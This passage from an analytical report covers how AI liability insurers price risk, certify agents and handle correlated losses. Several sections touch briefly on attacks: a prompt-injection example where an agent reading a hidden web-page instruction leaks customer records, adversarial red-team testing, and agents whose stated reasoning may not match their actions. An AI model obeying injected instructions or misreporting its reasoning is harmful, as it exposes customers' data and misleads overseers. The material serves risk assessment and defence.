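By testing the chatbot, an underwriter can estimate roughly how often it gives bad advice but learns little about the other terms. If a newspaper story raised the share of harmed customers who sue from 2% to 6%, the expected loss would triple to $900,000, even though the model had not changed. Awards vary even more. The Air Canada and Wolf River cases both began with a false statement by an AI system, but Air Canada had to pay only a partial refund, while Wolf River is claiming more than $110 million.

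Underwriters have few past cases to learn from. Researchers at George Washington University counted just over 150 American lawsuits over AI incidents in the five years to April 2025, according to Armilla AI. The Geneva Association says the customer usually knows far more about the system than the insurer does. Armilla and AIUC deal with these problems mainly by examining the systems, while Testudo studies the lawsuits.

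### Armilla's trigger

Armilla evaluated and audited models before it sold any insurance, according to an early profile by Lloyd's. Its first liability policy also depended on evaluating models. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article, reports that the policy would pay out only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, for example if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. A single mistake would not be enough. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, said that Armilla first judges how likely a model is to get worse, and that customers receive compensation if it does.

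A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% triples the share of wrong answers, from 5% to 15%. Under this trigger, the customer bears the losses from the usual 5%, and part of the pricing problem resembles Munich Re's because the underwriter can estimate from tests how likely such a fall is. But the policy as described would not pay for a single ruinous mistake by a chatbot that stays at 95%. The insurer also decides whether performance has fallen, so a customer without its own test records would struggle to dispute the decision.

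A policy that pays only when a product's score falls from its initial level offers no protection against a product that was bad from the start. A poor chatbot that starts at 85% would have to get worse before the policy paid. The insurers therefore turn such products away. Tom Graham, a partnership head at Chaucer, said the insurer would not cover systems it judged too prone to breakdown, but he did not give a threshold.

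Even this narrow cover may have been better than what customers had. Preet Gill of the broker Lockton said that a general technology errors policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Lockton offers Armilla's policies to its clients, so Gill had reason to stress the gap.

Armilla has since widened its liability cover to include defamation, data leaks and wrong decisions by agents. An accuracy score is less useful for assessing these risks, so the underwriter has to know more about how the customer uses the system. If a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, whether its wrong answers could defame someone depends on what its owner lets it talk about. An agent's score matters less than whether it can spend money or delete files without approval.

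Wider cover also overlaps more with cyber insurance. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and a company's agent reads the page, follows the instruction and sends out customer records. This attack, called a prompt injection, could count as either a hack or a model failure. Vanguard AI, the package that Armilla and Chaucer launched in February 2026, specifies which policy covers what. Chaucer's policy is the main one for security breaches, ransomware, outages and failed technology services. Armilla's policy covers losses that result from the model's behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred". If an incident involves both a cyber event and a model failure, the insurers divide the claim by type of harm, according to EIN Presswire.

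In the prompt injection example, the cyber policy might pay for the stolen records, and the AI policy for any false promises the agent made to customers while under the attacker's control. The public announcement gives only the principle, and the result in a real case would depend on the contract terms. Chaucer has money at risk under both policies, which helps the customer because Chaucer has less reason than an unrelated cyber insurer to insist that the other policy should pay. However, other Lloyd's insurers share the risk on Armilla's side.

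### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC built its insurance around AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it released in 2025. According to ElevenLabs, the standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Fortune reported that Rune Kvist, an AIUC co-founder, compares it to SOC 2, the security certification that start-ups use to win the trust of large customers.

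AIUC gave a hypothetical example of how the standard works in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. A company's agent issues refunds, and it might make an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The company first shows how it has restricted the agent by supplying the settings that determine which tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and a record of every tool call. The company can also require human approval for sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job. The final report lists what went wrong, what the company fixed, the results of the retest and the risk that remains.

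The submission also advises companies to keep records of what an agent did and not to rely on the agent's explanation of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. Such records would help an insurer establish whether the agent exceeded its authority or a member of staff had approved the refund.

To be certified, a company hires an auditor accredited by AIUC. The first was Schellman, an audit firm, and BSI now offers a similar service (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every three months. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, says AIUC runs these tests while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says the auditor is responsible for them. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains if more companies seek certification, though it also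 reports criticism of the standard.

The tests use a library of more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, meaning attempts to make the agent misbehave. Mindgard says that many are variants of one attack, such as the same malicious instruction in another language. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents.

ElevenLabs, whose customers use its platform to build voice agents, was the first company to take out a policy based on the certificate. ElevenLabs says in its announcement that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that such tests generate the risk profiles insurers need. The announcement does not include the number of failures or how the results affected the premium.

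An insurer needs to know how many of these tests bear on each kind of loss. If ElevenLabs spread them evenly, each category had about 417, which could easily miss a rare failure. The invented airline chatbot at the start made a false promise once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who held 417 ordinary conversations with it would have a 96% chance of seeing no false promise, and even 5,835 conversations would miss the problem more often than not.

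Adversarial tests find weaknesses faster because the tester is trying to provoke them. But if an agent fails 2% of attacks, an insurer cannot work out what share of its conversations will fail without knowing how often attacks happen. These tests are therefore better for finding faults to fix than for estimating how often a customer will make a claim.

A certificate for ElevenLabs also doesn't certify every agent its customers build. ElevenLabs says that agents on its platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", and that one customer's property-inquiry agent was certified in four weeks. The remaining work presumably concerns what ElevenLabs cannot control, such as the customer's instructions and data. An insurer would need to examine those too, since a well-built voice agent with an out-of-date price list will still quote wrong prices.

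### Hallucinations under three frameworks

Two better-known frameworks also deal with AI risk. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance. Both differ from AIUC-1 in what a company would have to do about a chatbot's hallucinations.

AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces this control, D002, which is mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. The company must keep a report of the results and records of the testers' qualifications and independence. A related control, D001, covers safeguards while the agent is running. Prediction Guard, for example, sells software that checks on every call whether an answer is supported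 by its sources, and keeps a log that a company could show its auditor.

ISO 42001 applies to the company's procedures. An airline would have to identify false promises as a risk, decide how to deal with them and review whether its measures were adequate. NIST's guidance is similar in this respect. In comparing its framework with the final draft of ISO 42001, NIST matches its own advice on periodic review to the ISO clauses on assessing and treating risk. NIST lets the organisation decide how often to do the review.

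| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular AI agent | The organisation's management of AI | The organisation's management of AI risk |
| Response to hallucinations | Outside experts test the agent's output | The organisation assesses the risk and decides how to treat it | Guidance on assessing and managing the risk |
| Frequency | At least every three months | At intervals the organisation plans | The organisation decides |
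| Certificate | Yes, from auditors that AIUC accredits | Yes, from accredited certification bodies | No |

AIUC-1 is the most useful of the three for an underwriter who wants to know how often a chatbot gives false answers, because it produces a recent test report. But two certified companies' results may not be comparable. Mindgard says the standard leaves the specifics of adversarial testing to the auditor and the company. If companies have as much freedom in testing for hallucinations, a chatbot that gets 1% of easy questions wrong could look safer than one that gets 3% of hard questions wrong.

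Trout and colleagues think that some of the most valuable information an underwriter can gather is what the people in charge of AI risk know, what powers they have and how they have performed before. A quarterly test would show that an airline's chatbot had started to invent discounts, for example, but somebody at the airline would still need the authority to switch it off. ISO 42001 is more relevant to these questions about management. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor holds both certificates.

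### Testudo's litigation records

Testudo looks at who has sued over AI, and for what. Chief executive George Lewin-Smith told Ross (2026) that its software scans American litigation data and analyses where the liability comes from. Testudo can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors": the customer's business, what it uses AI for and which company supplies the underlying model. Reinsurance News reports that Testudo's method doesn't require deep integration, so a customer can apply without months of testing.

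According to Testudo's data, California and Illinois have the most AI lawsuits (Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025)). Reinsurance News reports an average settlement of around $4 million. Claims for breach of contract, invasion of privacy and misrepresentation are more common than the copyright disputes that attract most attention. Many cases arise from customer service, marketing content and recommendation algorithms.

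These records fill some of the gaps in the calculation at the start of this section. They show what kinds of AI use lead to lawsuits and how much defendants pay, neither of which a model test can reveal. Suppose 50,000 companies use customer-service chatbots and 100 of them are sued in a year. If each lawsuit ended in a $4 million settlement, the expected loss per company would be $8,000, before legal costs. (Apart from the settlement figure, these numbers are invented.)

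The estimate would soon be out of date. Atrium, one of Testudo's insurers, cites Testudo's figure that litigation over generative AI is growing by 137% a year. At that rate, the 100 lawsuits would become 237 a year later, and the expected loss would rise to about $19,000 if the number of companies using chatbots stayed the same. But that number would also grow, and an insurer that counted only lawsuits could not tell whether chatbots had become riskier or just more common.

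A few enormous cases can also distort an average. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated to train its chatbot, equal to 375 settlements of $4 million. An insurer of ordinary businesses would probably exclude that case from its average, but would still have to decide how many smaller outliers to include. Court records don't include complaints that companies settle before anyone sues.

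Testudo's policy limits one source of delay. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it is a claims-made policy, which means it covers claims made during the policy period. If it instead covered harm done during that period, lawsuits could arrive years later. With claims-made cover, Testudo learns sooner whether a year was profitable and can change its prices at the next renewal.

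The main weakness of a quick quote is that the insurer cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. Two retailers may use the same model for the same purpose, but only one may check the chatbot's promises before customers see them. If both pay the same premium, the careless retailer gets a bargain and the careful one may go elsewhere, leaving the insurer with the worse risks. Testudo analyses customers' liabilities and works with them to reduce the risk, which may partly make up for this. Its method could also be combined with Armilla's or AIUC's, since an insurer can use tests to estimate how often a system fails and lawsuits to learn what failures cost.

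### Pricing from test scores

Trout and colleagues propose such a combination. They would use tests to estimate the probability of a failure in the first section's premium formula until insurers have enough claims data.

The underwriter would first ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and how much people supervise it. A useful check is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. An airline's refund agent could easily have all three, since it reads messages from strangers, looks up bookings and pays out money. Requiring a person to approve each refund would remove one of these powers.

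The next step is to test the system. General benchmarks, which give many models the same questions, are good for a first comparison but too imprecise for pricing a particular system's risk. For that, Trout and colleagues recommend performance evaluations, which measure how often the customer's own system fails at its normal work. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, shows how bad a failure could be. If several agents work together, testers can corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error or pass it on. Trout and colleagues call this chaos testing, a method borrowed from software engineering.

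The estimated probability of a failure comes from the performance evaluation. The paper calls the results "quasi-actuarial" because they look like a table of past losses but come from simulations. Their advantages over real claims data are that they apply to the customer's own system and describe its current version instead of one that may be two years old. The estimated cost of a failure comes from past incidents, including ones that didn't involve AI. For example, if a chatbot reproduces a copyrighted text, the legal risk is much the same as if an employee had done so. Red-teaming sets the upper end of the cost estimate, for example by finding the most sensitive record that an attacker could extract.

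Another invented calculation for the airline shows how this might work. In 20,000 realistic test conversations the chatbot makes four false promises, a rate of 2 in 10,000. It holds a million conversations a year, and each false promise costs $800:

> 4 ÷ 20,000 × 1,000,000 × $800 = $160,000

The underwriter gives a 25% discount for good safeguards, makes no adjustment for the sector, adds 10% for accumulation risk and wants a margin of 20%:

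> $160,000 × 0.75 × 1.1 ÷ 0.8 = $165,000

The price is less precise than it looks because it depends on only four observed failures. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 in 10,000, which would put the expected loss before adjustments between $44,000 and $410,000. Running more simulated conversations would cost little and narrow the range, but simulated customers may ask different questions from real ones, and a larger sample would not correct that.

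The discount for safeguards can also count them twice, because the measured failure rate already reflects any safeguards that were on during the chatbot's test. Trout and colleagues intend the adjustment for features whose effect on expected loss is hard to measure, such as protection against attacks that the evaluation didn't include. For example, they distinguish CaMeL from filters that a clever attacker can get past. CaMeL is a design that separates an agent's instructions from the data it reads, which gives firm guarantees against prompt injection. Insurers in other fields price such differences. According to the paper, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security.

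Usage is easier to measure in principle. Insurers normally use a company's size or revenue as a proxy, but a large firm may have one little-used document summariser while a small one runs all its customer service with agents. Trout and colleagues would like insurers to use the number of requests a customer sends to the model, much as motor insurers use driving data, and they want model providers as partners to make this possible. A provider could also report which version of a model the customer was using, whether its content filters were on, and whether a chatbot approved for customer support had started giving financial advice.

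Some of this is already practice, but much of it is still a proposal.

| Part of the method | What insurers and agencies do now | What Trout and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Armilla assesses models; AIUC's insurers use certification tests | Use evaluation scores in place of missing claims data |
| Safeguards | Chaucer declines systems that break down too often; AIUC-1 requires controls | Give graded discounts for better safeguards |
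| Usage and sector | Testudo asks about the business and how it uses AI | Measure actual usage, with data from model providers |
| Accumulation | Insurers can exclude some shared failures | Add a surcharge based on models of correlated losses |
| Monitoring | Quarterly tests under AIUC-1 | Collect usage data continuously |

Trout and colleagues concede that thorough underwriting of this kind is now "very hands-on" and would be too slow and expensive for many customers. They expect automated tests and data from model providers to reduce the cost. They would also like a common score for agents, modelled on American property insurers' score for towns' fire protection. Property insurers charge lower premiums in communities with better fire services and water supplies, and AI insurers could do the same for companies with up-to-date safeguards and good test results. But property insurers can check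 their score against decades of fires.

An annual premium alone cannot solve the problem of monitoring. Trout and colleagues suggest auditing a customer, giving it time to fix any faults and then auditing it again. Customers that fixed the faults would keep their terms, while others would pay more or lose their cover at renewal. AIUC-1's quarterly tests already do part of this, but Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails one. A customer might have to repair its agent quickly to keep a certificate that its own contracts require.

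### AIUC's conflicts of interest

Test scores are useful to an insurer only if the tester has reason to report them honestly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors, and that compulsory liability insurance would be better because insurers would have their own capital at stake. An auditor that approves a dangerous system usually keeps its fee even if the system later causes harm.

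Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares it to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser and Mindgard both cite Zack Korman, a security researcher who has argued that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

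AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The summary of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, likewise says that the tester has "skin in the game".

AIUC is a managing general agent, so another insurer pays the claims, and how much AIUC itself could lose depends on its contracts. Mindgard names Beazley as one such insurer and says that AIUC earns commission, which may include a bonus when claims are low. If AIUC earned 15% on the $137,500 premium from the first section, it would receive about $20,600. If the airline then made a $3 million claim, AIUC would keep that commission but might lose a bonus, while the insurer would lose nearly $3 million. The insurer could withdraw after repeated losses, but this would affect AIUC more slowly than having to pay the claim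 itself.

The founders' argument also applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and a company can buy the certificate without the insurance. If an agent with a certificate but no policy fails, AIUC's reputation may suffer, but neither AIUC nor its insurers will face a claim. A buyer who relies on the insurance behind AIUC-1 should therefore ask whether the vendor has a policy.

Zeltser is also concerned that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A company could certify a simple version and sell a more powerful one. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC does propose a definition, and argues that an assessment should cover the whole system, including its tools, permissions and connected agents. It also lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, such as a different underlying model or a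 higher transaction limit. If AIUC added this definition to AIUC-1, vendors would have less freedom to choose what the certificate covers.

The outside auditors reduce some of the conflict. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and does not advise the companies it examines. But the vendor selects the auditor, and Zeltser warns that competition for repeat business may discourage close scrutiny, as promises of "fast and easy" audits have done with SOC 2. More auditors would make AIUC-1 less dependent on AIUC but would also make it easier for vendors to shop around. Some companies that help write the standard also seek certification under it. ElevenLabs, for example, is a technical contributor and was the first customer to hold the insurance. Technical contributors know where agents fail, but they benefit if the requirements suit their products.

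AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and its founders include former Anthropic employees. Many agents that AIUC might certify run on models from Anthropic or its competitors. AIUC could favour Anthropic by testing competitors' models more harshly or by charging less to insure agents built on Anthropic's models. None of the critics cited here gives evidence that it has done so, and the insurers behind its policies would lose money if it underpriced those policies. The conflict would become much more serious if AIUC assessed Anthropic itself, because the same judgement could then affect Anthropic's certificate, its premium and the value of Mann's main company.

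## Do these assessments predict or reduce losses?

If the specialists' assessments predict losses, systems that score well should later produce fewer or smaller claims than systems that score badly. If the assessments also reduce losses, insured companies should have fewer incidents than similar companies without insurance. An insurer could predict losses without reducing them if it picked out the safest systems but didn't make them any safer.

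### What would count as evidence

Insurers usually judge a line of business by its loss ratio, the claims they pay divided by the premiums they collect. For AI policies, that ratio could look healthy for years even if premiums are too low. The invented airline from the first section pays $137,500 for its cover. In an ordinary year the insurer pays $80,000 for 100 false promises, a loss ratio of 58%. In a year with a botched software update, it pays the full $3 million. The underwriter put the chance of a botched update at 1% a year. If it were really 3%, the expected loss would be about $168,000 and the insurer would lose money on average. But an insurer with 20 such policies would have a 54% chance of a year without a botched update, when it would report the same 58%.

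Comparing test scores with claims is more informative but requires many policies. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies to companies whose systems scored well and 100 to companies whose systems scored badly. Five companies in the first group and ten in the second make a claim. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. The insurer would need about 870 policies in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between claim rates of 5% and 10% at the usual standard of statistical significance.

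Showing that insurance makes companies safer is even harder, because insured companies already differ from uninsured ones. In the Geneva Association's survey, companies that used generative AI extensively, or had already had a serious incident, tended to be more interested in insurance. They would probably have more incidents than other companies even if their insurer gave excellent advice. Insurers' choice of customers biases the comparison in the opposite direction, since Chaucer, for example, turns away systems that break down too often.

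Insured companies may also notice more of their failures. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible wrong answers. A company whose insurer makes it monitor its agent could record more incidents than one that doesn't monitor. A fairer study would compare applicants that narrowly passed an insurer's assessment with those that narrowly failed, and count incidents in the same way for both.

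### Few claims and many opinions

Munich Re has insured models since 2018, so it may well know how accurate its estimates have been. But the small losses it paid when a fraud detector failed during the lockdowns do not show how many other models met their targets. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo have sold liability cover only since 2025 or 2026, and lawsuits often take months or years to resolve, so even a complete list of these insurers' claims would be short.

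Even people who sell the insurance don't yet know whether the newer firms' tests predict claims. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn from frequent audits over the next few years which controls reduce losses and which evaluation methods are most predictive. They also want regulators and Lloyd's to collect data on the number of affirmative AI policies, their premiums and their loss ratios. Until someone publishes figures like these, buyers have to take the accuracy of a specialist's assessments largely on trust.

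The biggest early claims may not reach the specialist insurers. Swift (2026) reports in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that existing types of policy are likely to absorb a few large AI losses. Many insurers that sell those policies have never asked customers what AI they use, so nobody could check whether a test score would have predicted the loss.

In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that run Lloyd's syndicates, asked underwriters for their opinions on hypothetical AI losses. It did so because credible underwriting and claims data were absent, according to *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026), published by ANZIIF, an Australian and New Zealand insurance institute. The survey had 144 respondents, 94% of them underwriters (CIR Magazine, *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*). They considered losses in professional indemnity,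 cyber, product recall, and accident and health insurance (LMA, *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, 2026).

This survey is the source of the first section's figure that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. The underwriters were more confident about one scenario, for which the Lloyd's Market Association reports that 64% of responses agreed that testing by risk managers reduced the risk to an acceptable level "in most cases". Another 9% agreed that testing was adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and the other 27% called it inadequate.

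Trout and colleagues compare the overall figure with a Deloitte survey in which one business in five reported mature governance of AI agents, and infer that many underwriters misjudge their clients. They concede that underwriters may have chosen to insure better-run businesses, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and the two questions covered different things. The Lloyd's question covered AI in general, while Deloitte's covered autonomous agents, which many policyholders may hardly have used in mid-2025. Deloitte's respondents also rated themselves. Most importantly, neither finding links good management to fewer incidents. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that it collected no data on claims or on how policyholders manage risk. Underwriters who are too optimistic about their clients could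 still correctly identify the safest ones.

### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven to see whether driving is becoming safer even when traffic grows. AIUC tried to build an equivalent measure for AI in an appendix to the paper by Trout and colleagues.

Its incident index averages four series: news-based reports in the public AI Incident Database, OpenAI's figures on content moderation, Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reported content, and lawsuits over generative AI. Its usage index averages the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. AIUC set each series to 1 in 2023 where it had data for that year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

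> 3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%. AIUC also compared some of the series directly.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | Down 80% |
| Public incident reports and companies' spending on models, 2023–2025 | About twofold | 25-fold | Down 91% |
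| Lawsuits and companies' spending on models, 2023–2025 | About threefold | 25-fold | Down 88% |
| OpenAI's content moderation and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | Down 12.5% |

AIUC recalculated the ratio leaving out each data series in turn, then each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both public incident reports and lawsuits, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures were the only incident data left. AIUC attributes this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

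This check cannot correct a bias that several series share. Journalists may stop reporting chatbot errors once they become routine, and people may sue a year or two after the harm. In either case the ratio would fall even if AI systems were no more reliable. AIUC itself suspects that under-reporting is a serious problem in the incident database. The comparison within OpenAI uses data from only one company and shows by far the smallest improvement. But it covers only one year, and OpenAI may have become better at finding violations.

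The index also mixes actual harm with misuse that a company blocked and accusations that no court has ruled on. It has only three annual data points. It also leans towards consumers, while the specialists mostly insure businesses. AIUC acknowledges these limits and calls the result directional.

Even if the 80% fall is real, insurers should expect more claims. Suppose the airline's chatbot followed the two indices exactly. Its failure rate would drop by 80%, but it would hold about 19 times as many conversations, so its 100 false promises a year would become 377 and their cost would rise from $80,000 to about $300,000. An insurer that based the premium on the airline's revenue would miss this increase.

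The cost of each incident may be rising too. Trout and colleagues point to the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025 and 2026, which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. The index also doesn't separate insured systems from uninsured ones, or tested from untested, so it can't show whether the specialists' assessments have any effect.

### How quickly the data age

A good claims record would soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold during a one-year policy and 64-fold during a two-year lawsuit.

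Companies give more capable agents more to do. An agent that only explained the refund rules last year may be paying refunds this year, and an underwriter can learn little from last year's claims about how often it will pay the wrong person. An airline that keeps the same narrow chatbot may see little change in its claims, however, and task length does not measure how often an agent makes mistakes.

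Data on how often AI systems fail can go out of date with each new model. Testudo's litigation records should keep some of their value for longer, because the cost of a lawsuit depends little on which model made the mistake.

Ageing also makes the assessments harder to validate. An insurer that sold 200 policies a year would need more than four years to reach the 870 policies in the earlier example, and by then its customers would probably have replaced most of the systems it had tested. Five insurers of that size could reach 870 in one year if they pooled their records and tested in comparable ways.

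In most new lines of insurance, the first company to sell policies collects claims data that its competitors lack, and can price risks that they cannot. Trout and colleagues argue that in AI this advantage will erode within months, so insurers would lose little by sharing their data. They add that hallucination rates are easier to share than details of cyberattacks, because the rates don't help attackers or identify anyone. Sharing would benefit AIUC, which has few claims of its own and could learn from larger insurers' records.

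Munich Re may have more to lose, because its claims data on conventional models, such as those that estimate battery health, should stay relevant for longer than claims data on agents. An early insurer of agents would also have staff who have seen which test failures later led to claims, and their experience would remain useful after the data was out of date.

One benefit of the speed of change is that AI insurers could find out much sooner than motor insurers whether a new safeguard prevents losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI developers go through a full cycle of development, use and learning in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars.

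### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, since its insurers also had few loss records and covered a technology that kept changing. It grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal information. People whose data had been stolen began to sue, and insurers offered to pay the legal costs. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, because it believed insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

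*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers largely failed to predict or reduce losses, partly because they lacked good data. Companies had to report breaches of personal information but could keep most other attacks quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received an unexpected surge of ransomware claims, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

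Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones because they relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) but forget that some old accounts lacked it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that many insurers kept the questionnaires because more thorough checks might have annoyed customers. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium as before.

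Insurers learned less from claims than the government had hoped. The lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use the record in court. An insurer could therefore pay for hundreds of breaches without finding out which safeguards would have prevented them.

The same gap already exists in AI security. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. To judge whether access controls help prevent breaches, an underwriter would also need to know what share of the companies without a breach lacked them. If that share were also 97%, the data would show no benefit from the controls.

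Trout and colleagues read the cyber record more favourably. They cite figures on the 20 largest cyber insurance groups from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators. The quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They conclude that careful selection, compulsory security measures and advice to customers led to fewer and smaller claims.

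These figures are weak proof because they group insurers by loss ratio, which is the result they are supposed to explain. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the best five and the worst five would still be about 53 points apart on average. A wave of ransomware would widen the gap, since a few huge claims would hit some insurers and miss others. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by raising prices. If it pays $60 in claims on $100 of premium and then doubles the premium, its loss ratio falls from 60% to 30% even though it has prevented no attacks.

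The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers did well year after year. Trout and colleagues mention two insurers, Beazley and Corvus, that also provide extensive security services and report low loss ratios. But those ratios might be low because the insurers chose safer customers, rather than because the services reduced losses.

A survey of German businesses comes closer to the right comparison. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% in the economy as a whole. This is the best evidence they offer that insurers reduce harm, but companies that buy insurance may have been investing in security anyway. The figures also show only growth, so insured companies could have started with higher losses.

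Insurance can even increase crime. Some researchers believe that ransomware gangs profit from insurance because insured victims can afford to pay. If the gangs then attack both insured and uninsured companies more often, comparing the two groups would not reveal the harm.

Cyber insurers also pay only part of the cost of an attack. Trout and colleagues put the insured share at 28% of the losses in an average breach, among companies that have cover. An insurer that spent $100,000 to prevent a $300,000 breach would save only $84,000 in claims, so it would lose money on a measure that was worthwhile for its customer. AI policies with low limits and many exclusions would create the same problem.

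### Would AI insurers do better?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat this history. Companies can hide most AI failures, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and few insurers have the staff to examine a complex system. Insurers that compete for customers will also be tempted to keep their checks short. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports without waiting for insurers.

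They make exceptions for visible, frequent risks, such as self-driving car crashes. They also accept that narrow performance guarantees, like Munich Re's, can work where AI has been in use for some time. Their doubts apply mainly to generative AI and agents. Testudo's quick quotes resemble the crude pricing they describe. AIUC's quarterly tests are the kind of expensive check they expect competition to discourage.

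Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have learned from their mistakes. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud providers, and many require multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Trout did the research for the paper before he joined AIUC. He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurance will need government help, including transparency rules.

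The scans address part of the objection. An insurer that checks for an unprotected account no longer depends on the customer's memory, and AI insurers can go further by testing a chatbot directly. This shows that insurers can measure security better, but not that their customers suffer fewer attacks.

Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall, with well-controlled loss ratios. This is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's view that pricing by size and industry may be enough to keep insurers solvent. Trout argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive risk, because a company pays more as its activity grows. Such premiums would give an airline a reason to use its chatbot less, but not to have an employee check the chatbot's promises, even though checking might prevent more losses.

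In an earlier paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care that comes from being insured. He finds that insurance has less scope to reduce harm from small risks and from accidents that harm a company's own customers, because customers and courts already punish careless sellers. By that reasoning, the airline has good reason to fix its chatbot whether or not it is insured, and the specialists' current policies cover the losses that insurers can do least to reduce.

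Medicine offers a more encouraging precedent. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims to find out what was harming patients, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Other medical advances probably contributed. AI insurers also have a harder task, because patients' bodies stay the same from decade to decade, while a safeguard that works on one AI model has to be checked again on the next.

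## What happens when one failure hits many policyholders?

The airline in the earlier examples pays $137,500 for its cover and could claim $3 million. Its insurer can afford the claim because most of its other customers will claim little or nothing that year. Insurers call this diversification, and it works only if customers' losses happen at different times and for different reasons. House fires in different cities meet this condition, but hurricane damage doesn't, because one storm hits many houses at once. Businesses as different as an airline, a law firm and a shop may all rent the same AI model, so one fault in it could cause losses at all three at the same time.

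### A portfolio of 1,000 policies

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Its expected loss is $10 million a year.

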